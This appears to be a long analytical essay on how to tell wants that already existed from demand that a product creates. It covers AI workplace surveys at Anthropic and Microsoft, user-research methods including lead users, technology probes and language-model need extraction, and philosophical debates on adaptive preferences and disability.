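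Hayek was right that the origin of a want does not settle whether it is worth satisfying, but his argument depends on people having many competing influences. A reader can choose among thousands of novels and ignore the reviews, whereas a woman in labour usually hears from one expert and, as Johnson and Rehavi note, has little chance to get a second opinion. Hayek's argument is much weaker in her case, and may also be weaker for someone who takes most of their advice from one AI assistant.

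### Work that people do only because they have AI

AI tools have recently made many kinds of office work easier, and two employers have asked their staff what work they now do that they did not do before. One of them, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025). They estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done without Claude. Examples included interactive dashboards, documentation, exploratory research and fixes for minor annoyances ("papercuts") that people had put up with.

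The questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, asked what share of people's current work with Claude "wouldn't have happened otherwise", meaning that no one would have done it if Claude hadn't. Respondents chose from five bands, from 0–20% to 80–100%. If Anthropic averaged the midpoints of these bands, a company where Claude led to no new work would still have scored 10%. The 27% also covers only work that involved Claude, which was about 59% of the total, so it amounts to roughly 16% of all work.

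Respondents had to guess what would have happened without Claude. They gave their names, worked for the company that sells it, and may have volunteered because they were keen on it. Anthropic acknowledges these problems. As a partial check, it analysed records of its coding tool and classified 8.6% of tasks as papercut fixes, but it cannot tell from the records whether somebody would eventually have made those fixes anyway.

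Even a perfect answer to this question would not show whether anyone had wanted the work. The 27% would include fixing a fault that has irritated a team of programmers for two years, which meets latent demand. It would also include a dashboard that a programmer builds because it takes ten minutes, then never opens again.

*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues, 2026) provides later evidence from Microsoft. In August 2026, the researchers invited 4,000 randomly chosen developers at the company to take a survey. One question asked whether AI now let them do anything at work that they could not do before. The researchers analysed 331 answers, using three AI models to sort them into categories that two of the researchers had approved. One researcher also classified 50 of the answers independently and largely agreed with the models.

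The percentages below are from the study. The last column is an interpretation, because the study did not classify the answers by kind of demand.

| What developers described | Share of answers | Likeliest kind of demand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar work, done faster | 45% | Existing demand at a lower cost |
| Work for which they had lacked the skill, knowledge or capacity | 24.2% | Often latent, but some may be new |
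| Work they could have done but had never started | 12.7% | Mostly latent |
| New work that exists because of AI, such as directing AI agents | 12.4% | Created by the tool |

These percentages are shares of people's answers rather than their working time, so they can't be compared with Anthropic's 27%. Only 8.9% of those invited responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. Nearly half of the answers described ordinary work done faster, although the question asked about things that had been impossible. Some of that speed may be imagined, since Choudhuri and colleagues cite an earlier study in which developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster.

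One developer's account is unusually clear evidence of latent demand. The developer had web pages that would have taken 80 hours to update by hand. Writing a program to do it without AI would have taken about 30 hours, which was still too long to justify, so the pages would have stayed out of date. With AI, it took one hour. The developer knew what needed doing, had some idea how long it would take, and was willing to spend at least one hour on it but not 30.

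One back-end developer, who works on the parts of a program that users do not see, had wanted to contribute to the visible parts but never had time to learn the tools, so that want existed before AI. Another developer's answer is harder to interpret. This developer was looking forward to side projects "that I would've never considered without AI". They might have wanted these projects years ago if someone had suggested they were possible, or they might want them now mainly because building things with AI is fun, and we cannot tell which from the answer.

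The work that exists because of AI comes closest to Galbraith's dependence effect. AI makes it easy to produce enormous changes to a program, which someone then has to check. One developer was building an AI tool to break these changes into smaller pieces, because colleagues could now generate changes covering 90 files. AI created the problem that this tool solves. The company may still get better software for less effort, but anyone counting new work as a benefit should exclude the work of managing AI.

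Outside these two companies, The Decoder's *Claude survey* describes Anthropic's much larger study of 81,000 Claude users. Among those who described a particular effect on their productivity, 48% mentioned being able to do more kinds of things and 40% mentioned speed. The respondents had all chosen to use Claude, so these figures probably overstate how common such gains are among workers in general. The figures also don't show how many people had already wanted to do those things.

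### Telling found demand from created demand

Better evidence would have to come from before the product arrived, or from changing how people encounter it.

**Earlier workarounds.** A workaround is an improvised way of getting part of what one wants when no proper means exists. Commuters who leave home at half past five to beat the traffic clearly want a faster journey at a normal hour. In an office, a dated list of postponed tasks is more reliable evidence of what staff wanted than their memories, because they wrote it before the new tool could influence them. For every task that staff postponed before they had AI, a company could check whether they completed it afterwards and whether anyone used the result. It would also need to count the new tasks that were never on the list.

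A workaround is good evidence that a want existed before the supply. The absence of one proves little, because people do not improvise a substitute for something they have never imagined, and they may not try if they think the thing is impossible. A list of postponed tasks may not reflect real wants either, since some ideas stay on it only because nobody bothered to delete them.

Demand that depends on novelty should fade within weeks or months, so a researcher can follow the same people and see who keeps using the product. The price must stay the same throughout, because people who quit when a free trial ends may be reacting to the price rather than losing interest. This test would identify products such as a dashboard that people open once and never use again.

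Continued use is weaker evidence that a want was there from the start. People who have moved to a distant suburb will keep using the highway whether or not they ever liked driving, because they now have no other way to get to work. People also keep using things out of habit. And they may stop using something they had wanted because it works badly, as captioning glasses might in a noisy restaurant.

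Demand that depends on a seller's encouragement should shrink when the encouragement stops. But people cannot buy something they have never heard of, so a fair test has to separate information from persuasion. Suppose a company gives 1,000 randomly chosen people a short, accurate notice about a new device, and gives another 1,000 the same notice followed by repeated recommendations. The price is the same for everyone. If 60 people in the first group buy the device and 100 in the second group do, about 40 of the second group's purchases depended on the recommendations.

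Some of the 40 may have missed the notice or not understood it, so the gap may not all be manufactured demand. Giving a third group an adviser who earns nothing from the sale would help to show how much of the gap remains when people are well advised. This follows the logic of comparing doctors with other patients. The 60 did not necessarily all have the want beforehand either, since even a neutral description can give someone an idea that they then come to like.

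Employers usually pay for the AI used at work, so heavy use does not show that staff value it. A company could give each team a budget to spend on AI or on something else, such as equipment or outside help, and see which tasks the team still pays AI to do. This would measure what the team values, which may differ from what individual members want.

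## How do user researchers find needs that people cannot state, and how well does it work?

Designers have to decide what to build before they have any sales to analyse. User researchers therefore try to find out what people need without asking them to name a product. They ask people what they are trying to do, watch them do it, look for people who have already built their own solution, or lend people something new and see how they use it.

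### Asking about the task

Market researchers use "need" loosely, for any benefit a customer wants from a product. In *The Voice of the Customer*, Griffin and Hauser (1991) separate needs from solutions. A computer user might need lines on the screen to look straight, without a stair-step effect, and a particular type of monitor is only one way to achieve that. Hewlett-Packard improved the graphics of its LaserJet III printer by rearranging the dots on the page. Engineers who had assumed customers needed more dots would have missed this cheaper solution.

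In a typical study, researchers interview 10 to 30 customers separately for about an hour each. The interviewer asks the customer to picture a task, such as reading on a computer, and describe what happens, then keeps asking for fuller descriptions until nothing new comes up. Several analysts then read the transcripts, list every need they find and merge the duplicates.

Griffin and Hauser tested how many interviews it takes to find customers' needs. They interviewed 30 potential customers for coolers, picnic baskets and other food carriers, and seven analysts found 220 needs in the transcripts. One need came up in 24 interviews, while 38 needs came up only once. On average, 20 of the 30 interviews were enough to find more than 90% of the needs.

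Griffin and Hauser used a model to estimate how many needs none of the 30 customers had mentioned. If each customer has a probability p of mentioning a need, the chance that at least one of n customers mentions it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Twenty interviews have a 99% chance of uncovering a need if p = 0.2, but only a 33% chance if p = 0.02. Using the values of p that best fitted the data, they estimated that 30 interviews had uncovered about 90% of all needs, and that 20 would uncover about 84% and 60 about 96%. After a second study, of office equipment, gave higher figures, they suggested that 20 to 30 interviews are enough to uncover 90–95% of needs.

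These percentages cover only needs that some customers would eventually mention. If p is zero for a need, no number of interviews will uncover it, and the model cannot count it among those missed. Griffin and Hauser discuss "exciting" needs, which few people mention but which delight customers when a product meets them. They say customers usually keep quiet about these needs because they don't think anyone could realistically meet them. The method is therefore weakest at finding these infeasible wants.

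In the office equipment study, two one-hour interviews revealed 51% of the needs and one two-hour focus group revealed 50%, so there was no sign that people in a group prompted each other to mention more needs.

Analysts also miss needs that customers do express. In the food-carrier study, the average analyst found 54% of the needs in the transcripts. The one professional among them was near the bottom of the range, and the engineering teams were near the top. Griffin and Hauser suggest that experts may have fixed ideas about what a need looks like, though a single expert is little evidence for that.

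### Watching people work

People often leave things out of an interview because they no longer notice them. In contextual inquiry, which Karen Holtzblatt and Hugh Beyer helped to develop in the late 1980s and 1990s, a researcher tries to capture these details by watching people do their real work. The researcher visits for two or three hours and acts like an apprentice. After a few questions about the job, the researcher asks the person to carry on working, watches, and interrupts when something is puzzling. The researcher also says what they think is going on, so the person can correct them, and goes over the main conclusions at the end.

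Suppose a bookkeeper prints every invoice, ticks it and throws it away. If someone asked her a week later how she processes invoices, she would probably forget to mention the printing. A researcher sitting beside her might guess that she doesn't trust the figures on the screen. When the researcher suggests this, the bookkeeper explains that her screen is too small to show the invoice and the order together. Without that conversation, the researcher might have designed a better way to check the figures.

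Asking people about their behaviour on the spot makes observers less likely to read their own ideas into it, but people may agree with a wrong interpretation out of politeness. The method also works only when there is behaviour to observe, so it cannot show what difficulties the woman with hearing loss would have at dinners she doesn't attend.

Researchers who visit a workplace often look for workarounds. They record each sticky note, private spreadsheet or skipped step, then ask what would go wrong without it, how often the problem arises and how much trouble the workaround causes. A workaround is good evidence of a want, but the need behind it may not be obvious. In 2008, Ross Koppel and colleagues studied hospitals where nurses were supposed to scan a barcode on the patient's wristband before giving a drug. They found 15 types of workaround, such as sticking copies of patients' barcodes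 on doorframes, and 31 types of cause, including dead batteries and wristbands that patients had chewed. An observer who wanted to sell faster scanners could easily have attributed all the workarounds to nurses' impatience.

### People who get there first

Eric von Hippel, an economist who studies innovation, proposed looking for "lead users", people who have a need months or years before most of the market and would benefit greatly from a solution. Many build one themselves. For example, some people added egg to their shampoo before companies sold shampoo with protein in it. A company that makes captioning glasses for people with mild hearing loss might start with people who have spent years reading live transcripts on their phones.

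Urban and von Hippel (1986), in *Lead User Analyses for the Development of New Industrial Products*, set out four steps:

1. Identify an important trend in the market.
2. Find users who are far ahead on that trend and have a lot to gain.
3. Ask some of them to design a product together.
4. Test the design on ordinary users.

The second step can use a survey or pyramiding, which *Searching for Lead User Innovations* describes. In pyramiding, researchers ask people with a strong interest in a subject to name someone who knows more about it than they do, then ask those experts the same question.

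Urban and von Hippel tried the method on software for designing printed circuit boards, where the trend was towards packing components more closely together. Of the 136 survey respondents, 23% worked for firms that had built their own systems, though suppliers had expected this to be rare. A statistical analysis picked out 38 respondents as lead users. Experts from five lead-user firms then designed a new system together, using only features that at least one of them had already put into practice.

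About 60 users compared a one-page description of this system with three alternatives. It was the first choice of 79%, against 10% for the system they already used and 5% for the best one on the market. Fewer than 7% chose a specialised system for curved boards, which Urban and von Hippel had included to check whether people would favour anything new. The lead users' design was also popular with users who were not lead users.

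This is good evidence that advanced users can describe something others will want, but weaker evidence that the method as a whole works. The favourite design existed only on paper, where it had none of the faults that people knew from their own systems, and nobody had to pay for it. Urban and von Hippel acknowledge that they did not compare it with a design by ordinary users, which might have been just as popular.

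In a 2002 study, Gary Lilien, von Hippel and colleagues compared five product ideas from lead-user projects at the manufacturer 3M with 42 ideas that the same divisions had developed in other ways. The lead-user ideas were forecast to bring in an average of $146 million a year after five years, about eight times the average for the other ideas.

However, these were 3M's internal forecasts, not actual sales. Yamashiro and Akimoto (2016), in *Reviewing the Usefulness of Lead User Method*, argue that this subjective measure makes the study unreliable. People excited about a new method may also be optimistic about the resulting products. Besides von Hippel, the team included Mary Sonnack, the 3M scientist who had helped turn pyramiding into a practical process for companies. The eightfold difference is too large to ignore, but with only five ideas and no sales figures, it doesn't show that lead-user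 products sell better.

Lead users can reveal wants that most people have not yet developed, as long as someone has the means to build a solution early. An engineering firm can write its own software, but a patient usually can't make a new drug. People with little money or free time may have strong needs but no way to build anything, so a search for inventive users is likely to miss them.

### Lending people something new

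Researchers can also give people a new option. One way is to watch people use a prototype, an early version of a planned product, and then improve it. Researchers use a technology probe earlier, when they don't yet know what to make. *Technology Probes* (Hutchinson, Mackay and colleagues, 2003) describes a probe as a simple, working device that people can use in many ways. Researchers install it, leave it unchanged for several weeks while they record how people use it, and then discuss the results with them.

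One of their probes was a digital board on which relatives in different homes could leave each other handwritten notes. They lent it to an American family spread across three households for six weeks, and to two Swedish sisters and their families for several months. The Americans wrote more than 120 notes, many of them attempts to coordinate things such as picking up the children. The Swedes wrote more than 200, and one sister played connect-the-dots with her niece. Afterwards, the American family used craft materials to build models of devices they would like. The parents made shared calendars for the fridge, while the grandparents made key hooks that showed who was at home.

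Hutchinson and colleagues believe that interviews would probably have missed some of what they learned, such as the sisters' habit of constantly exchanging messages. That is plausible, but they did not compare the two methods. They concluded that families want help coordinating and want to have fun together at a distance, and they admit that the second finding is "not a startling conclusion". Technical faults also affected how much people used the boards.

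Probes can uncover wants that people had never imagined or had thought impossible, which interviews and observation often cannot. But Hutchinson and colleagues expected their probes to change how families communicated, so when someone enjoys a probe, it may have met an existing want or created a new one. Researchers also use probes in widely different ways. In *A Systematic Review of the Probes Method*, which covers research with children and families, Ibrahim, Antle and colleagues warn that it can be hard to know which version of the method suits a project.

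### Remembering only the successes

Writers on these methods tend to illustrate them with successful products. *Transforming the Voice of the Customer* (Timoshenko, Mao and Hauser, 2025) mentions a snowplough company that noticed how often people have to turn from one narrow pavement onto another, and developed a plough that could turn on the spot. Griffin and Hauser describe a concentrated laundry detergent that sold well in Japan because it took up less space.

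These stories may be true, but we can learn little from them about how often the methods work. According to Timoshenko and colleagues, a typical study identifies 80 to 120 needs. If one of them later leads to a popular product, people can easily credit the research with discovering it and forget the others. Griffin and Hauser remark that exciting needs often seem obvious afterwards.

A fairer test would include every project, whether or not it succeeded. Griffin came close to this in 1991 with a study of 35 projects that used Quality Function Deployment, a wider system for building customers' needs into a design. Only 27% had short-term benefits, such as lower costs or more satisfied customers. 83% had long-term benefits, such as a better development process, but a better process doesn't guarantee a product that customers want.

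### Language models as analysts

Customers rarely state a need clearly. Timoshenko and colleagues describe a customer who complained that a new toothbrush lacked the old one's 30-second timer. A professional analyst restated the complaint as a need to know how long to spend on each step of cleaning your teeth, which a company could meet without a timer.

To automate this work, the researchers trained a small language model, Vicuna 13B, on 1,549 pairs of customers' statements and the needs that professionals had drawn from them. They tested it on wood stain, a product absent from the training data. Three professional analysts judged needs drawn from 150 sentences, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each need. They accepted the trained model's statements as proper customer needs slightly more often than those of other professionals, and found them just as detailed. The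 model's statements were also slightly more faithful to what customers had written.

Without the extra training, the same model did much worse and often just paraphrased the review. Vicuna dates from 2023, so this result is weak evidence about whether current models would need such training.

The trained model also found a wider range of needs than the professionals had found in their original study:

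| | Professional analysts | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review sentences covered | 1,000, chosen from 14,341 | All 14,341 |
| Main groups of needs found | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Subgroups found | 24 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Share of the final list of 117 needs | 48.7% | 84.6% |

The comparison is uneven because the model covered about 14 times as much text as the professionals. This is still an advantage, since professionals could not practically read everything. The model can find needs that customers imply without stating, but only if they write reviews, and people who have never considered staining their own floor are unlikely to review wood stain.

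*LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* goes beyond implied needs to software that people have never asked for. In 2026, Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues tested a system called LENS on twelve interviews, each about an hour long, with staff at a cybersecurity company. LENS used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to extract the requests that staff had made and then suggest others, based on their descriptions of their work and a list of the company's existing tools.

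In one interview, a participant asked for a single place to see how well each analyst was performing. LENS also suggested software to write up managers' one-to-one meetings and software to screen recordings of analysts' calls. Managers spent two hours a month per analyst listening to these recordings, and LENS predicted that the screening software would save 30 to 60 minutes of that.

LENS produced 104 such suggestions. Two experts from the company rated them, and on average judged that 75% would save time. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.54 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One expert thought 57% of the suggestions would save a lot of time, while the other thought only 27% would.

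The experts' main complaint, in about 49% of their comments, was that LENS did not explain its ideas in enough detail to show that they were feasible. In another 22%, they pointed out that a suggestion depended on access to particular data or systems. In 16%, they said that LENS had overestimated what the company's tools could do. LENS made these mistakes even though it had descriptions of the tools. An assistant that misjudges feasibility could raise people's hopes for something they still can't have.

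The study also did not test whether anyone wanted the suggestions. LENS wrote each one in the first person, as a staff member's wish, but two experts rated it on how much time it would save. A manager might prefer to listen to the calls personally, and the analysts might object to software that judges all of them. Sivakumar and colleagues treat the suggestions as starting points for discussion, and say that future work should consider whether they are ethical and acceptable to the people affected. Asking the original interviewees would be a good first step.

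### The articulability gap

De Freitas and colleagues argue that language models will remain unable to find some wants. They use the term "articulability gap" for preferences that people can't put into words, often because no product has shown them that the want could be satisfied. They argue that a model trained on language can only surface preferences that someone has expressed, so more reviews, interviews or computing power would not help it find the rest. They think the only way to find these "hidden gems" is to watch people struggle with what they have, and they know of no AI fix.

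They are right that more reviews will not contain what reviewers never thought to say, but a model can infer things that are not in its data. Nobody in the LENS interviews had asked for software to screen calls, but the model suggested it by combining a description of tedious work with a list of available tools. That was a modest step, because both the work and the tools were familiar. It shows that a model can propose something the interviewees had not asked for, but not that it could find a want that nobody anywhere has expressed.

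Human observers also have to infer wants that people have never put into words. An ethnographer, a researcher who studies people by spending time with them, sees someone struggle and works out what might help. If the ethnographer's notes describe the struggle well enough, a language model could attempt the same inference from them. De Freitas and colleagues could reply that notes leave out too much, since some knowledge comes only from living with a problem. That is a good reason to doubt that notes are enough, but it doesn't rule out that AI systems could infer such wants by observing people more directly.

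Some AI systems can already learn from what people do as well as from what they say. Recommendation systems have learned from clicks and purchases for decades, and many current models can interpret images and video. In behaviour latticing, a recent technique, a language model connects records of a person's actions to infer their motives. A system that monitored the bookkeeper's screen could detect that she prints every invoice, even if she has never mentioned it. Observation by human researchers is therefore not necessarily the only way to find unspoken wants.

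However, watching the bookkeeper print the invoices might not show the system why she does it, so it might have to ask her. It also can't watch people use an option they don't have, such as a group dinner with captions. It could offer them a trial and see what happens, much as researchers do with a technology probe, but it would then have the same difficulty telling an old want from a new one.

De Freitas and colleagues' main example is the touchscreen smartphone. They say consumers in 2006 could not have expressed a preference for swiping because they had never encountered the possibility. But swiping is what Griffin and Hauser call a solution. Many people could have said they wanted to read a web page on their phone without pressing dozens of tiny buttons. An ethnographer could have seen their frustration with the buttons, but someone would still have had to invent the touchscreen.

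## What happens to a want that cannot be met?

User researchers look for signs of frustration, such as complaints, workarounds or trouble pressing tiny buttons. People who have stopped wanting what they can't get may show no frustration. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference and disagree about whether there is anything wrong with it.

### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox cannot reach some grapes and tells himself they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1982), the political theorist Jon Elster used the story to criticise utilitarianism, the view that the best choice is the one that produces the most welfare. Many utilitarians measure welfare by how far people get what they want. If someone fenced off the vine, the fox would lose nothing by this measure, because he no longer wants the grapes. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't get them, so his indifference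 is a poor justification for the fence.

The complaint applies to any method that counts only people's present preferences, including most surveys and sales records. In a preface to Elster's 1983 book, also called *Sour Grapes*, Richard Holton describes the extreme case in which people's wants adapt to whatever they have. Any policy would then satisfy them, so their preferences could not help anyone choose between policies.

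Elster's main historical example is the Industrial Revolution. The figures below are invented, but they follow his assumptions. They show how satisfied a typical person would be in three places, first with a villager's tastes and then with a townsperson's.

| | Village | Factory town | Richer town |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With a villager's tastes | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| With a townsperson's tastes | 3 | 6 | 12 |

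Villagers score 10 for satisfaction and have no wish to move. Once they live in the factory town and their tastes have changed, they score only 6, because they now want to live in a richer town and can't. But they wouldn't go back, since village life would now score 3.

If we know only which place people prefer, we cannot say whether the move was good, because villagers prefer the village and townspeople prefer the town. A utilitarian who could compare the scores would have to recommend the village, since 10 is more than 6. Elster finds this unacceptable. He thinks people who are no longer resigned to their circumstances have gained autonomy, which is sometimes worth a loss of satisfaction. Someone who cares only about welfare could reasonably disagree. Either way, people may become less satisfied when their options improve, so a fall in satisfaction doesn't show that they never wanted the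 improvement.

Elster cites a similar pattern from *The American Soldier*, a study of the United States army during the Second World War. Soldiers were more frustrated about their chances of promotion in the services where promotion was more common. One explanation is that seeing others promoted gave them excessive hopes. Elster suggests another, that soldiers elsewhere had stopped wanting promotion because it was so rare. We cannot determine which is right from a survey of satisfaction.

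### Adapting, planning and learning

Elster describes adaptation as a process that people are not aware of. He contrasts it with character planning, in which people notice that they are frustrated, understand why, and set out to change what they want, as Stoic and Buddhist teachers advised. Character planners usually try to think more highly of what they have, while people who adapt tend to downgrade what they can't have, often more than they need to.

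Suppose an office worker fails to get a promotion. She might decide to make the most of her free time, which is character planning. She might come to feel the top job was never worth having, which is adaptation. Or she might tell herself that her bosses fear her ability. Elster calls this rationalisation, because it distorts her view of the facts rather than her tastes. Strictly speaking, a fox who believes ripe grapes are sour is also mistaken about the facts.

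Learning from experience can change preferences too. A farm labourer may be reluctant to move to the city but prefer it after a year there. Moving back to the countryside will not by itself reverse that preference if he has learned what city life is like, but it probably will if he has merely got used to the city. Elster thinks we should give extra weight to preferences that people have learned, but not to those that simply follow their circumstances. He admits that reversibility is an imperfect test, since an addict's preferences can also be hard to reverse.

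A study of colostomies shows how hard it can be to separate learning from adaptation. In 2006, Dylan Smith and colleagues asked people how much of their remaining life they would give up to avoid living with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag. Current patients thought it much less bad than the general public did. Former patients rated it about as badly as the public, although they had also lived with one, so what current patients had learned from experience may not fully explain their view. Perhaps they had adapted, and the adaptation wore off in former patients after surgeons reversed the colostomy. Former patients may also have misremembered what it was like. The study compared different people, so it cannot show how any one patient's view changed.

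Elster also tentatively proposes a test based on the preferences themselves. If someone's preferences are autonomous, changing the options open to them should never reverse their preference between two things. Losing an option may make them indifferent between the two, or make them notice finer differences between the options they have left. But a fox who prefers raspberries to strawberries has no reason to start preferring strawberries because he has lost the grapes.

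The woman with hearing loss who turns down group dinners would pass this test if she used to prefer dinners to films and now doesn't mind which she misses. She would fail if she used to prefer tea with one friend to an evening alone, can still follow that conversation well, and now prefers to be alone. Failing would not prove that she had adapted her preferences to her hearing loss, because people's tastes also change with age. Elster concludes that "ethics needs history", and the test does require a record of what she preferred before, which her present preferences don't provide.

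### Is the hidden cause the problem?

Elster's main objection to adaptive preferences is that they are not autonomous, but he admits that he cannot define autonomy. Colburn (2011) points out in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* that this makes the argument circular. If autonomous wants are those left over after we remove the bad ones, we can't use autonomy to explain why the ones we removed are bad.

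Colburn proposes that people are autonomous when they decide for themselves what is valuable and live accordingly. Covert influences, which explain a person's preference only while the person is unaware of them, undermine this autonomy. In an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes adverts for ice cream on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice. People in the audience then want ice cream and think this is because it is nice. If they found out about the adverts, they would either find another reason to want it or start to see the desire as an unwelcome craving. In the same way, the fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he realises that his only reason for thinking so is that he can't reach them.

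A preference is not covert just because its cause is unconscious. Most people don't decide to be hungry, but they can still know why they want food. Character planning is also acceptable on this account, because the planner knows what they are doing.

If Colburn is right, telling people how they came to have an adaptive preference should either weaken it or lead them to hold it for another reason. An observer could therefore learn something from how a person responds to such an explanation. However, many people know they have adapted and are happy about it. A widow might say she came to love living alone because she had no choice. By Colburn's definition her preference is not adaptive, since its cause isn't hidden from her, but an observer would still want to know whether she would like company if it were available.

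### Would the person keep it?

Another approach is to ask whether people would stand by the preference now, whatever its origin. Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, quotes a test by the philosopher Donald Bruckner. By this test, an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it after examining it, even if they never do examine it, and the widow's preference easily passes.

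Breakey gives the example of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her talent. As an adult she loves the game, and taking it away would harm her, however badly her parents behaved. Adapting can also be sensible. People who keep pursuing something impossible face repeated disappointment and use up time and money they could put into something else.

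Much depends on what counts as examining a preference. Someone who has been told all her life that her wishes don't matter may think carefully about her low expectations and still endorse them. We could require her to know all about the alternatives first, but hardly anyone knows that much about lives they haven't led.

Breakey also argues that philosophers have confused several kinds of change. The first two columns below summarise his descriptions, and the third is mostly an inference from them.

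| What happened | Does the person still want the thing? | What might happen if it became available |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They came to believe that having it, or wanting it, is wrong | Yes, but they resist the desire | They may still refuse it |
| They learned that nothing they do helps, or that their wishes don't count | Yes, but they no longer act on the desire | They may not try to get it without evidence that trying works |
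| They let go of a desire that was making them unhappy | No | They may not care, or may come to want it again |
| They came to believe, without evidence, that the thing is bad | Not while they believe this | They may want it after trying it |
| They got into the habit of dwelling on its faults | Yes, underneath | They may quickly admit that they always wanted it |

An observer has little reason to disturb someone who has let go of a desire, since that person may be content. Someone who has learned to be helpless may be just as quiet but is not content.

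### Does it matter what people settle for?

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum worry more about what people settle for. Sen often cites a health survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows in Bengal were an especially deprived group. Sen argues that the widows had come to regard poor health as normal. A government that relied on these answers to assign doctors would have wrongly favoured the widowers.

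Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for policy. She bases her proposals on a list of central capabilities, things that everyone should be able to do or be. She acknowledges that the list includes things that many women have not wanted for themselves. She partly answers the charge of paternalism by saying that governments should give people these capabilities without making them use them. For example, a woman should be able to earn an equal wage, but nobody should force her to take a job.

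One of Nussbaum's cases is Jayamma, a labourer at a brick kiln in southern India. The kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them any chance of promotion. Nussbaum reports that Jayamma neither complained nor protested, because she knew this was how things were and would be. She also accepted an unfair division of the family's income, but she fiercely defended herself against physical abuse.

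Jayamma may not have wanted equal pay, or she may have wanted it but seen no point in asking. An observer would hear no complaint in either case, though her willingness to stand up for herself in other ways gives some support to the second reading. The philosopher Serene Khader, who has her own proposals for when outsiders should intervene, has noted that Nussbaum relies on striking examples like this rather than a clear definition.

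Dorsey (2018) argues in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* that if the usual examples are troubling, it cannot be because the preferences are adaptive. A woman with few choices in life might come to love gardening because it is the only hobby she can afford. Another might come to accept her husband's violence because she cannot afford to leave. Both have adapted in much the same way, but only the second case is alarming. This suggests asking whether what a person prefers is good for her, rather than how she came to prefer it.

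That seems right about what is wrong in such cases. But an observer often cannot see directly what is good for someone, so the history of a preference can still be useful evidence. A woman who formed a preference when she had nothing better to choose from had no chance to find out whether she would like something else more. That is a reason to check, but not to assume that she is mistaken. Philosophers have not settled the matter, and *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) treats the number of competing explanations as a sign of how little they agree.

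### Contentment and disability

If some preferences only reflect what people have settled for, somebody has to decide which ones are suspect, and may get it wrong. Barnes (2009) argues in *Disability and adaptive preference* against treating disabled people's contentment as mere adaptation. The reasoning is often circular. An observer assumes that disability makes life worse, hears a disabled person say that she is happy, and decides that she must have adapted. The observer then has no way of discovering that the assumption was false.

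Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ..." Reasoning?*, quotes Barnes's comparison with an earlier prejudice: most people today think it is common sense that being disabled is worse than not being disabled, just as most people in the 1950s thought it was common sense that being gay was worse than being straight. The comparison shows that wide agreement among people who are not disabled is weak evidence for their view of disability, though it does not prove the view wrong.

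Begon (2020) argues in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice* that a preference can be an unreliable guide to just policy and still be a reliable guide to the person's own interests. A wheelchair user who never goes to the town hall may be right that she has a good life without it. The council should still build a ramp, and it can justify doing so without claiming that she is secretly unhappy.

Studies of people who become disabled have produced mixed results. In 1999, Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people, and 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. In a 1978 study, Philip Brickman and colleagues compared 29 people who had been paralysed in accidents with 22 others. The paralysed group rated their present happiness at 2.96 out of 5, against 3.82 for the comparison group. That gap is fairly large,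 and the researchers had no measurements from before the accidents, though people often cite the study as evidence that we can get used to almost anything.

Later studies followed the same people over time. Richard Lucas (2007) tracked 679 people in a German survey for an average of about seven years before and seven years after they became disabled. He also studied 272 people in a similar British survey. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, a moderate to large drop, and recovered little. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008) analysed the same British survey differently and estimated that people recovered about 30% to 50% of the loss, depending on how severe the disability was.

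These studies measure satisfaction, which is different from wanting. A man may be as happy as he was before his accident and still want to walk, or at least to get into the cinema. Some of the lasting unhappiness may come from lost income or inaccessible buildings rather than from the disability. Even so, the incomplete recovery supports Barnes. If people adapted fully to everything, their reports of contentment would tell us very little. But many people evidently do say when their lives have got worse, which is a reason to believe those who say their lives are good.

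### Films about people who had succeeded

In 2014, Tanguy Bernard, Stefan Dercon, Kate Orkin and Alemayehu Seyoum Taffesse reported an experiment in rural Ethiopia that tested whether people would aim higher if they saw that more was possible. They chose 18 households in each of 64 villages and randomly divided them into three groups. One group watched about an hour of short documentaries about people from similar communities who had succeeded in farming or small business without help from the government or charities. Another watched Ethiopian comedy, and the third watched nothing.

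The researchers asked people what income, wealth and social status they hoped to reach, and how much education they wanted for their children. Six months later, aspirations had risen modestly among those who had watched the documentaries, but not in the other two groups. The documentary group also saved and borrowed more, had more children in school and spent more on their schooling. A follow-up five years later found lasting effects on investment, including in education.

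The comedy group shows that the results did not come simply from an outing or from watching television. The documentaries gave nobody money, land or a loan, so they did not directly widen what viewers could do. They may have changed what viewers believed they could do, which fits the idea that some people had lowered their hopes to match a mistaken view of their chances.

However, the documentaries also presented success as admirable, so they may have given viewers new ambitions. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because it measured what people hoped for but not whether they had once hoped for it and given up. The effects were also larger among people who had higher aspirations to begin with, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to revive abandoned wants.

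### What happens when the option opens

Once a preference has fully adapted, a person's words and choices agree. The woman with hearing loss says she likes quiet evenings, spends them quietly and may sincerely feel that nothing is missing. An observer could watch her for years, using any model of choice, and find no gap between what she wants and what she has. The best remaining evidence is whether her preference reverses when the option she lacked becomes available.

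A fair test has to offer her a real option. If we invited her to a noisy restaurant with captions that barely work, we would learn only that she dislikes noisy restaurants. Several small dinners, with captions she has already tried in private, would be a better test. One evening would not be enough, because she may be nervous at first or enjoy the novelty.
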